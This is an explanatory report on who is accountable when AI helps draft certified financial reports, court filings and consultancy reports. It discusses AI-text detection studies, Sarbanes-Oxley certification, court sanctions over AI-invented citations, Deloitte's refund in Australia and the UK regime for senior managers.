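Researchers can also look for signs of AI in the published text instead of relying on what companies admit or know. Giulia Redigolo of Esade, a Spanish business school, and Niccolò Marcarini of Cattolica University in Milan did this for the risk factors in US annual reports, where companies list what could go wrong. Redigolo describes their study in Esade's *When AI writes risk* and its podcast *From progress to loss*. They analysed more than 5 million sentences from 2019 to 2024 and found 38% more sentences that they classed as AI-generated after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

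That figure is easy to misread as the share of sentences that AI wrote. A rise of 38% needs a starting level, so the detector must have classed some sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed. Hardly any company could have drafted its risk factors with AI in 2019, so most of those early hits were probably false alarms. Redigolo's summary does not describe the detector or give its error rate, and the true share of AI text depends heavily on both:

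share flagged = (AI share × detection rate) + (human share × false-alarm rate)

A 38% rise in flagged sentences can imply very different amounts of AI writing, depending on the detector's error rates. OpenAI reported that a detector it later withdrew caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to CSFME, a research centre on financial markets. If people wrote every sentence, that detector would flag 9% of them. A 38% rise would bring the share to 12.4%, which implies that AI wrote about 20% of the sentences. With a detector that caught 90% of AI text and wrongly flagged 5% of human text, the same rise would bring the share from 5% to 6.9%, which implies that AI wrote only about 2%.

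Redigolo and Marcarini also found that risk factors with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. In the minutes after companies filed such reports, investors traded less, and prices moved less and more slowly. Redigolo suggests that investors may struggle to spot what is new in uniform language, or may have stopped reading closely because they expect to learn little. She adds that small investors traded more in these companies, and she worries that they take a polished document at face value.

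The link between AI and uninformative text is plausible, but the detector could have created part of it. Such tools often flag smooth, predictable wording, which includes standard legal phrases written by people. If the detector mistakes boilerplate for AI, reports full of boilerplate will appear to contain more AI and also be less informative to investors. A company with nothing new to report may also be more willing to let AI do the drafting. Ruling out these explanations would require showing that the same company's risk factors became less informative when it started using AI, even though its risks had changed as much as before.

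*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls, found the opposite. More AI-generated language was associated with larger share-price responses to earnings announcements, smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and more accurate analyst forecasts. The benefit was larger when the chief executive's own speech was unclear or inconsistent in tone. Managers with stronger incentives to mislead the market used less AI text, and statistical tests suggested that the AI language itself caused the improvement. The two results could both be right, because a clear script helps an unclear speaker, but a list of risks loses its value if the drafting removes the details that distinguish the company from others.

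*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, by Irons, provides the best check on the detectors. Using two commercial detection models, Irons found that AI-like text increased after early 2023 in the prepared remarks on earnings calls, but not in managers' answers to questions. The same managers spoke in both parts of the call, so if the detectors were only picking up a change in how managers talk about business, AI-like text should have increased in the answers too.

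Estimates of how much corporate text is written with AI vary with the type of document. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study of 537,413 corporate press releases, which found that AI had helped write up to 24.3% of the text on one distribution service. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* puts AI's share of new content in company disclosures in 2024 at no more than 4.5%. Companies may use less AI in documents that carry more legal risk. The detectors may also miss more AI text in those documents, because accountants and lawyers edit an annual report far more than most press releases. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* notes that the press-release detector is less reliable on heavily edited text.

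### When the author becomes a reviewer

Suppose an analyst at Halvery Pumps used to write the paragraph explaining why a division's sales rose. She called the regional sales managers to ask what had happened, and the division's controller then read her paragraph and signed the sub-certification. If a sentence looked odd, he could ask her where it came from, and she might remember that a sales manager had mentioned a distributor's right to return pumps.

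Halvery now gives an AI system the ledger, the budget and last quarter's report, and the system drafts the paragraph in a few seconds. The analyst edits it, and the controller signs as before. The controller can still ask the analyst about an odd sentence, but she can tell him only what she checked. He can also ask the system, but it will generate a new answer rather than recall a conversation with someone who knew. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI write that "you cannot hold a tool to account for what it produces." The system also cannot sign a form or report an exception on its own behalf.

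Most sub-certifiers lose less from AI drafting than it might seem, because they are usually senior people who were already reviewing text that someone else wrote. They do lose an author who found things out while writing. The analyst at Halvery used to make calls because there was a blank page to fill, and nobody had listed those calls as a control. The company could therefore stop making them without noticing that it had removed a safeguard.

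AI could also find things the analyst would have missed. If Halvery had let the system search its contracts and emails, the system might have found the promise to the distributor before anyone thought to ask about returns. Companies in the FRC's study already use AI to spot anomalies and inconsistencies. A company could end up with better information than before if it uses AI to search for problems as well as to write, but probably not if it only uses AI to write faster.

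### Wording a figure, explaining it and creating it

The danger depends on what the system contributes. In the simplest case, it only puts finished figures into words. If the draft reads "revenue rose 4% to $300 million", a reviewer can catch errors by comparing both numbers with the closed ledger. Omitted updates are harder to catch, because a system that revises last year's text can get every number right and still repeat a statement about the business that is no longer true. Redigolo suggests checking whether the company's risks changed more than its description of them.

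Explaining a change in the figures is riskier because the cause is usually not in the ledger. An AI system with access only to sales data might write that revenue rose because of strong demand, when a sales manager had actually persuaded a distributor to order early. The false explanation is plausible and fits the figures. A system without access to Wells Fargo's misconduct files could easily have written Tolstedt's explanation of the slowdown without anyone intending to mislead. Officers certify the overall picture that investors receive, so a wrong reason for a correct number can make a report misleading.

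AI errors are most serious in proposed journal entries because, once accepted, they enter the accounts themselves. Suppose the system estimates that Halvery owes $240,000 for freight bills that have not arrived, when the true figure is $420,000, and an accountant accepts the entry. When a careful reviewer later compares the AI-drafted commentary on freight costs with the ledger, the two match because both contain the same mistake. To catch it, the reviewer has to check the shipping records, which few people would do for a sentence that already agrees with the books.

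Ash Mehta, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Maurer that in late 2025 companies sometimes asked AI to calculate an entry, such as a sales reserve under French accounting rules, and the finance team then checked it. AI generally did not post entries to the books. Mehta also described an emerging idea in which AI works on its own and people step in only for exceptions, but he thought it would take a while to become common. Software for some of this work was already on the market. Choi and Xie's *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* outlines a field study of a product that classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts for accounting firms.

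### Does the officer still have a reasonable basis?

Sampath (2026), who manages finance projects at a Big Four accounting firm, argues in *When AI Writes the Number* that AI weakens the officer's grounds for signing. The Section 302 certification rests on the officer's knowledge, which in his view assumes a reasonable basis for believing the figures. When people prepared the numbers, that basis was a chain of employees who could each explain their judgement. A model leaves a gap in the chain because it "cannot be deposed" and cannot take an auditor through its reasoning. The basis must then come from how the company tests and controls the model, but Sampath says many companies have not settled who is responsible for that. Finance points to the IT department, IT points to the vendor, and the officer signs without anyone having accepted responsibility.

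The argument has some legal support, although the phrase "reasonable basis" does not appear in Section 302. In *Jensen*, the Ninth Circuit required a "sufficient basis" for believing that a certification is accurate. A finance chief who could say only that the AI system drafted the passage and nobody checked it would have a hard time meeting that test.

Sampath's main example is weaker because the task didn't require AI. An automated process at one of his clients approved payments that met every threshold in the system, but the payment data were wrong, so the company overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. He rightly says the control confirmed that the payments met the rules, but not that the data were correct. A program from the 1990s could have made the same mistake. The example shows the older danger of automating an approval without checking its inputs.

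One could also reply that officers have relied on software they do not understand since long before 2002. Few finance chiefs could explain how their ledger system combines the accounts of 40 subsidiaries, but nobody thinks this makes their certifications worthless. They have good grounds for trusting the software without understanding it, because others have tested it and it has a long record of adding up correctly.

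Falcon Windsor and Insig AI partly answer this reply by distinguishing ledger software, which looks up an answer or calculates it by fixed rules, from generative AI, which produces a likely answer. A test of the ledger in March is good evidence about June, because the same inputs give the same total. An AI system that drafted a revenue note correctly in March may draft it wrongly in June, particularly if the vendor has changed the model in between. The difference is not absolute, since Chiu cites research in which AI systems sorted and organised information very consistently over many runs. A consistent system can still be wrong, however, if it misreads the same rule every time. Human analysts are not perfectly consistent either.

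A company can still measure how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose Halvery picks 200 AI-drafted statements at random, compares each with its source and finds no errors. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at 3 divided by the number of items checked, which is 1.5% here (with 95% confidence). That is probably more evidence than most officers ever had about their analysts, but up to 15 statements could still be wrong in a report with 1,000 of them. The result also covers only the kind of statement Halvery tested. If the sample contained only figures, it provides little assurance about the reasons given for a rise in sales.

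Sampath also overstates how well the old chain worked, since many sub-certifiers signed the same general form every quarter. An officer who has a measured error rate for the AI and a named reviewer may have a better basis for certifying than one who relied on an analyst whose work nobody had checked. His argument holds where a company has replaced the analyst with AI and hasn't measured its error rate. The payments case and the low share of British companies that require human oversight suggest this is a real risk, but neither shows how common it is among American companies.

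### Who asks whether AI was used?

The officer would rarely learn about AI use from sub-certification forms, since only 3% of the companies in EY's survey ask about AI. The survey began within weeks of Maurer's article. EY says the share could grow as regulators' expectations and disclosure risks develop. Most of the companies review their questions at least once a year, so the 3% figure may already be out of date.

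A company can learn about AI use in other ways, such as from its own software records. Adding a question about AI use may help less than it appears to. If senior staff in the United States see as little of the early drafting as the British survey suggests, a division president could honestly answer "no" about a passage that a junior employee drafted with AI, so the people who prepared the text would have to answer too.

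Investors may not find out either. When Maurer wrote in October 2025, companies were expected to disclose AI use that was material to their business, but no rule specifically required them to say whether AI had helped compile their financial reports. AI use would seldom be material if the AI only reworded checked figures, but it might be if the AI proposed a large part of a company's accruals, especially if the company had not tested the AI.

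The SEC positions that KJK reviewed in February 2026 mostly concern what companies and advisers claim about AI, rather than who drafts their reports. The agency has brought several cases over "AI-washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. In April 2025, it and the Justice Department accused the founder of the shopping app Nate of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that overseas workers were completing by hand. A finance chief who says that AI writes the annual report could face a similar charge if the claim were materially false. These cases do not establish how carefully anyone must check an AI draft before certifying it.

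In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended more guidance on AI disclosure. It wanted companies to report separately, where material, on how AI affects their internal operations and their dealings with consumers. Preparing the accounts is an internal operation, so the recommendation could cover AI drafting, but the committee only advises the SEC. KJK, a law firm that offers to help companies comply with regulators' approach to AI, goes further. In its reading, regulators treat AI that strongly influences the drafting of filings as part of a company's core operations, and expect the company's leaders to understand what can go wrong.

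The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors, has addressed professional judgement more directly. According to Sampath, the board said in public remarks in 2025 and early 2026 that AI should support judgement, not replace it, and that there should be clear records of how people generated and reviewed the output. The board has no authority over the officers who certify, but its view could still affect them indirectly, since an auditor who must keep such records has good reason to ask a client for the same.

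## Who has been blamed when signed AI-drafted documents contained errors?

The best-documented errors in signed AI-drafted work are in court filings, where lawyers have cited cases and quotations that a generative AI system invented, or "hallucinated". A judge who suspects this can order everyone involved to explain, often in sworn statements, so it usually becomes clear who drafted, read and signed the document. Companies rarely publish that much about how they prepared a report that contained errors.

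### What a lawyer certifies by filing

By filing a document in an American federal court, a lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

Both Rule 11 and the content paragraphs of the Section 302 certification limit the signer's promise to what he or she knows. But Rule 11 also requires the signer to certify that he or she has checked, so a lawyer who never checked a citation breaks the rule even if he truly knew of no error. Section 302 has no such wording about the content of a report, but in *Jensen* the Ninth Circuit added a similar requirement that officers have a sufficient basis for signing.

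The Supreme Court described the lawyer's duty in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", and held that courts could punish only the lawyer who signed, not the law firm. The rule has since changed, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations in all but exceptional circumstances. The lawyer's own duty is still objective. A court asks whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable at the time of filing, and doesn't have to find bad faith.

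### Three lawyers and five false citations

The fullest account of a chain of people failing to check AI output is in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prisons, against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 the firm filed two motions about discovery, the stage at which the two sides obtain evidence from each other. The motions contained five false citations in total. When Johnson's lawyers and the judge looked for one of the cited cases by name, they could find only a 1939 decision about a traffic offence.

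William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and added the cases without looking any of them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He said he did not usually check citations from his supervisors. Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned the second on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes, looking mainly at the facts and headings. He assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it.

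Cranford relied on Reeves, Lunsford relied on both of them, and Reeves relied on ChatGPT. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used it. Cranford's account fits the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, in which employees felt less responsible for a problem once a superior had signed, although here the superior had only edited the draft and had not signed it.

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. They also had to send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their other cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. She imposed no fines. She did not punish the firm, Butler Snow, or two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions but who had not worked on them. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI errors in June 2023 and required written permission and full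 checks for any use of AI in legal research. Reeves admitted ignoring this policy.

Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, so Judge Manasco had to rely on the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that all three men met this standard. That finding is easiest to accept for Reeves, who knew the source of the citations and had been warned about it. Cranford's conduct looks more like ordinary carelessness, which Rule 11 would have covered without a finding of bad faith. The exclusion of discovery motions may also have helped the firm, which would normally have shared responsibility under Rule 11.

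Before Judge Manasco ruled, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the lawyers' other filings since April 2023 in Alabama's federal courts and the federal appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabrications, which helped persuade her not to suspend the three men from practising in her district. The review also suggests that Cranford and Lunsford had been trusting citations that were almost always real. That record explains why nobody in the group thought to check, but it reflected how the lawyers had found citations in the past, so it stopped being good evidence about new ones when Reeves switched to ChatGPT without telling anyone.

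Judge Manasco was stricter with Lunsford than the SEC was with John Stumpf of Wells Fargo. The SEC called it unreasonable for Stumpf to rely on sub-certifications after a long series of warnings. Lunsford had no warning about these motions and had worked with Reeves for more than a decade. The difference is defensible because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on how much work it takes. Anyone can look up five citations in a few minutes, but a chief executive cannot personally recount a national bank's products.

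### An outline passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, two law firms represented the same client. Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who incorporated it into the brief they filed. Nobody at either firm appears to have checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that Copeland had used AI and did not ask whether he had.

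In a 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed to handle disputes over evidence, found that about nine of the 27 citations in a ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two he could not find. Later that day, K&L Gates sent a new version without them and thanked him for catching the errors. The new version still contained about half a dozen other errors.

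Wilner thought this second filing was perhaps the worst part. The lawyers had learned that their research was unreliable but removed only the examples he had mentioned. When a division at Halvery Pumps reported one unrecorded promise to a distributor, head office asked whether the other three divisions had made similar promises. The equivalent here would have been to recheck all 27 citations and ask where the outline had come from.

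Wilner threw out the briefs, refused the client's requests for evidence and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. Of this, $26,100 covered his own fees for the matter and $5,000 went towards the other side's legal costs. He penalized no individual, calling the episode a "collective debacle" and accepting the lawyers' apologies as sincere. He said the client was clearly not at fault, and she did not have to pay any of the money, but she lost the chance to obtain the evidence.

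Wilner and Judge Manasco reached nearly opposite results within three months of each other. Wilner made the firms pay but did not penalize the individual lawyers, whereas Judge Manasco punished only the lawyers. Their reasons were more alike, since both found conduct equivalent to bad faith and wanted to deter other lawyers. But Butler Snow could show that one lawyer had broken its policies, while in *Lacey* the errors passed through two firms that each had a chance to stop them.

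Wilner also admitted that he had found the brief's arguments persuasive and had looked up the cases to learn more. He worried that he had come close to including those cases in an order.

### Two judges and their staff

Judges can make the same mistake. On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued an opinion containing made-up quotations in *In re CorMedix*, a securities lawsuit involving a drug company. Neals (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, breaking the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Neals had previously communicated his ban on generative AI only by word of mouth, and he has since put it in writing.

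In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, lawyers for the state complained that the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law, and mentioned four people who did not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

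Both judges said that their staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, but that someone had published an early draft by mistake before that review. If so, the AI errors reached the public because the reviewers never saw them, and the judges' offices lacked a control to stop drafts from leaving before review was complete.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed "the final rulings", which could mean either the faulty versions or their replacements. Neither judge's letter mentions a signature. If they signed the faulty versions, each signed a draft he says had not gone through review, and neither letter explains how that happened.

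Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff must attach a printout of every cited case. The printing rule is a clever way to catch invented cases, since they can't be printed. But it would do little to catch errors like those in his own order, most of which concerned the parties, the facts and the wording of the state law.

Neither letter mentions a penalty for the judge. Both judges said they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, but did not say what it was. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and people who represent themselves, not to judges. Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said in a speech published by the committee that which assistant had made the errors "ultimately doesn't matter", since a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025),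 the federal courts' interim guidance from July 2025 also includes a reminder that people who use AI and those who approve its use are accountable for the resulting work.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and its final report in July. On August 22, a journalist acting on an academic's concerns asked about references that seemed to be false, in an inquiry that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. The report attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about modular software design, though the journalist said the article argued against excessive conditions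 on welfare. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the original report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte (2025) told Australia's finance department that its staff had used AI at the very end of the work, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. An AI system completing a citation has to fill in whatever is missing, and it can invent a plausible title as easily as it can supply a real one. A manager who asked whether AI had drafted the report could have received an honest "no" without learning of this risk.

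Deloitte said in the same letter that people had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, on October 14, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, sent the employment department a letter in which she apologised and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts can be true if people reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. Gorton didn't say in the letter which step failed or who was responsible.

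The employment department was also angry about disclosure. It had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but not for citations. Deloitte told the finance department that the employment department knew the cause of the errors. The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references and "at no point" mentioned AI. It demanded the return of the final payment of A$97,587.11, citing the quality of the report and Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI. CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract price of roughly A$440,000.

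Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. This is plausible if, as Deloitte said, AI was used on the text only after the analysis was finished. The lawyers in Alabama and California could make a similar argument, because real cases supported most of the legal points for which they had cited invented ones. Neither Wilner nor Judge Manasco gave them credit for this. Manasco called it "a stroke of pure luck" and added that leniency would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusion to skip the checking.

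### Penalties by role

| Document | Who used AI | Who reviewed the result | Who signed or issued it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama motions | A partner, to add citations | The head of the practice group skimmed one of the two | The lawyer who wrote the first drafts | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral to licensing bodies for all three; none for the firm |
| California brief | A lawyer at one firm, for the outline | Nobody checked the citations | The other firm | $31,100, shared by the firms; none for individuals |
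| New Jersey opinion | An intern | Nobody, before it was published | The judge's office | None announced for the judge; undisclosed action over the intern |
| Mississippi order | A law clerk | Nobody, before it was published | The judge's office | None announced for the judge; undisclosed action over the clerk |
| Australian report | Consultants, for citations and a case summary | Consultants, who missed some errors | Deloitte | Refund of the final payment |

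In these five cases, blame did not consistently fall on the person who used the AI or on people of a particular rank. In Alabama, the two men who had not used the AI received the same penalty as the one who had. The Alabama judge held the most senior lawyer responsible along with the others, but in the two judges' offices, only the most junior people seem to have been disciplined.

People's conduct after someone questioned the document seems to matter more. Wilner gave particular weight to the incomplete correction. Judge Manasco held it against Lunsford that he asked to miss the hearing within hours of her order, before finding out how far the problem went. Wilner's order also describes a 2024 New York case, *United States v. Cohen*, in which a lawyer told the court that she had been unable to verify citations in a colleague's brief. Her statement is the closest equivalent in these cases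 to an exception on a sub-certification. The judge declined to find bad faith, though the colleague had also said he would have withdrawn the citations if given the chance.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case that Judge Manasco cites, the court punished lawyers who never saw a motion but had let a colleague sign it for them. Manasco released the two uninvolved Butler Snow lawyers partly because there was no sign that one of them, Daniel Chism, had delegated his signature, and the other's name was there by mistake. A sub-certifier who lets an assistant submit the quarterly form runs a risk closer to the Wyoming lawyers' than to Chism's.

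### What the case counts can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations since April 2023. In June 2026, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put the total at 1,600 cases from 35 countries. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to a blog analysis by the vendor Vaquill (2026). The total therefore grew by more than a third in about four months.

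The growth doesn't prove that lawyers are becoming more careless, because more of them may be using AI, opponents have learned to look for invented cases, and members of the public send in examples. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts said in October 2025 that it did not systematically track such cases nationally.

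Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, and an allegation alone does not normally qualify. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed, errors that lawyers quietly corrected before a judge ruled on them, and drafts that a reviewer fixed before filing. It would be a poor sample for estimating how often human review works because it excludes successful reviews.

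Judge Manasco drew a stronger conclusion from the number of cases. Courts had mostly imposed fines of between $500 and $5,000, and she reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The growth in AI use weakens this argument, since the rate of misuse could have fallen while the number of cases rose. But a simple calculation supports her view of the fines:

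expected fine = chance of an invented citation × chance that someone catches it × fine

Suppose one unchecked motion in 50 contains an invented citation, courts catch half of these, and the fine is $3,000. Only the fine is a real figure. Skipping the check then costs the lawyer an average of $30 in fines. If checking takes $200 worth of the lawyer's time, it pays for itself only when the total penalty is equivalent to at least $20,000. A judge might therefore prefer penalties that could damage a lawyer's reputation and drive away clients. In another case from the law firm Ropes & Gray's tracker of court orders, the court made a lawyer file a copy of its order in every case he joined over the next 12 months.

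Repeated warnings have not stopped false citations. In January 2026, Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote that such citations could harm the reputations of judges named as authors of invented opinions. Her wording nearly matched that of *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York ruling.

### Certificates about AI use

Some courts now require more than the general certification in Rule 11. Lawyers may have to disclose whether they used AI, or certify that they checked the result. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a requirement of the second kind, added to one southern state's court rules in 2026. Filings there must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", regardless of how they were found.

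The second kind would probably have worked better in Alabama. Cranford did not know about ChatGPT, so he could honestly have certified that he had used no AI, but not that he had confirmed each case existed.

There is little reason to expect either certificate to have a large effect on its own. Lawyers already certify in nearly every filing that they made a reasonable inquiry, and Butler Snow's policy of full checks did not stop Reeves. A specific sentence may still remind lawyers what the inquiry has to include, but this would be hard to show. A court that introduces a certificate may also start looking harder for false citations, so it could catch more of them even if lawyers had improved. Checking random samples of filings from courts with and without the rule would be a better test than counting the cases that judges catch.

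Many American judges have not introduced rules on lawyers' use of AI. Judges Neals and Wingate both wrote that they had none, and in October 2025 the committee responsible for Rule 11 had no pending proposal on AI.

### Why invented citations get caught

Anyone with access to a legal database can search for a cited case, and if it isn't there, that usually settles the dispute within minutes. Opposing lawyers also have a strong motive to look, as Johnson's lawyers did.

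Other errors take more work to find. Wilner had to read *National Steel Products*, a real case, to discover that a quotation attributed to it wasn't there. Somebody had to know Carney's article to see that Deloitte's report had cited it for an unrelated point. According to the UNC Law Library, a 2025 article found that specialised legal AI systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions may do better.

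A wrong figure in a company's accounts is even harder to catch from outside, because the invoices and contracts that would disprove it are inside the company. Errors of judgement are the hardest to catch, because no database lists the right answer. If an AI system estimates that 3% of customers will not pay and the true share is 5%, the error may be due to carelessness or bad luck.

Known cases overrepresent the AI errors that readers catch easily. Suppose AI drafts contain 100 invented citations and 100 bad judgements, and readers catch 60 of the first and 5 of the second. A list of known cases would include twelve times as many invented citations, although the two errors were equally common. The court cases are therefore poor evidence of which mistakes AI makes most often, though they are good evidence of how people rely on one another's checks.

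None of the cases here involves a certified financial report. If an AI draft did cause a restatement, outsiders might not know that AI was the cause, because the company would have to explain what was wrong with its accounts but not necessarily which software had proposed the entry. If Halvery had to correct the AI system's low estimate of its freight bills, its investors would read that the company had underestimated an expense. Unless someone had recorded where the estimate came from, the finance chief would not know that the AI system had produced it either.

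## How would a certification chain for AI-drafted work have to differ?

Sarbanes-Oxley certification is a poor template for AI-drafted work because signers vouch for a report's content based only on what they know. A better chain would record what each signer checked and give the company some idea of how good the checking was. British financial regulators already judge senior managers by the steps they took.

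### Reasonable steps at TSB

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a senior manager of a bank has a written statement of the parts of the business he or she is responsible for. The manager must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that those parts comply with the regulators' rules. A manager who knew of no problems can still breach this duty by failing to look for them.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB. This was the first enforcement action under the regime's conduct rules for senior managers, according to the law firm Doyle Clayton's note *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023). The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes a series of written assurances that worked much like a certification chain.

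TSB was moving from the computer systems of Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. SABIS, a sister company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, was building the platform with the help of 85 subcontractors, and Abarca was responsible for TSB's dealings with it. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, which may have made him readier to trust its word. The assurances came in the two weeks before the move:

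- On April 4, 2018, SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready. Three replied by the next day.
- On April 5, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident. It said that some tests were still to come and that it expected no trouble from the fourth subcontractor, which replied on April 10.
- On April 17, Abarca attested to TSB's board that SABIS was prepared. He covered this in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."
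- On April 18, TSB decided to go ahead.

The data moved successfully that weekend, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took at least eight months to resolve it.

All but one of the written confirmations had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS did not pass the subcontractors' confirmations on to TSB at the time, and TSB left SABIS's letter out of the board's papers. The directors therefore read a single paragraph with no caveats, written by a man who had not seen the subcontractors' confirmations.

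The PRA objected mainly that the confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" rather than reports of finished work. It found that Abarca had relied too much on SABIS's letter. He had not asked for an updated version or ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that went live early. The PRA set the fine at 15% of his annual income, or £116,600, and cut it to £81,620 because he settled.

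The PRA did not find that Abarca was dishonest, or that he broke the rules deliberately or recklessly. A similar lack of evidence about an American officer's state of mind would rule out a prosecution under Section 906 and a fraud claim under Section 10(b). The British duty therefore covers an officer who signs in good faith without checking enough, but it is uncertain whether American law does.

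The case is a limited precedent. Abarca had helped to postpone the move the previous autumn, and the PRA accepted that he and TSB never intended to go ahead before the platform was ready. The direct causes of the failure were mostly problems with configuration, capacity and coding, which a tougher exchange of letters might not have exposed. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

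Still, its objection is a good test for the wording of any certificate. "On March 3 we compared 200 of the system's statements with their sources and found two errors" reports finished work, and another person can repeat the comparison, whereas "We are confident that the system drafts accurately" states an expectation.

### How much assurance does the duty require for AI?

In 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were not doing enough about the risks of AI. One of its recommendations, listed in Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, was that the FCA should explain by the end of the year what "level of assurance" it expects from senior managers for harm caused through AI.

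All three bodies denied taking a "wait and see" approach and said existing rules already cover AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The FCA pointed specifically to the senior managers rules, as Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks that senior managers may have to answer for the AI tools used in their own business areas, and that they probably could not avoid this by blaming the heads of IT or risk. In Sampath's account of American companies, finance blames IT and IT blames the vendor. If Addleshaw Goddard is right, shifting the blame in this way would not help a British finance chief.

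The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which followed on October 19, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its work with firms testing AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise. It also found that some firms had relied on vendors' assurances without challenging or testing them, which is close to what the PRA had fined Abarca for.

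The FCA did not say how much checking is enough. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the guidance creates no new expectations, though a firm should be able to explain who oversees its AI models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the guidance shed little light on what regulators expect (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers also remain responsible when they use AI agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026).

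British firms therefore know who must answer for an AI error, but they must work out for themselves what counts as a reasonable check. A single figure for every firm would probably be a mistake, since a wrong capital ratio and a wrong reply to a customer do very different amounts of harm. The lack of any worked example is harder to defend when most firms in the sector use AI. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the share is 86%, based on a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England.

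### What COSO asks companies to do

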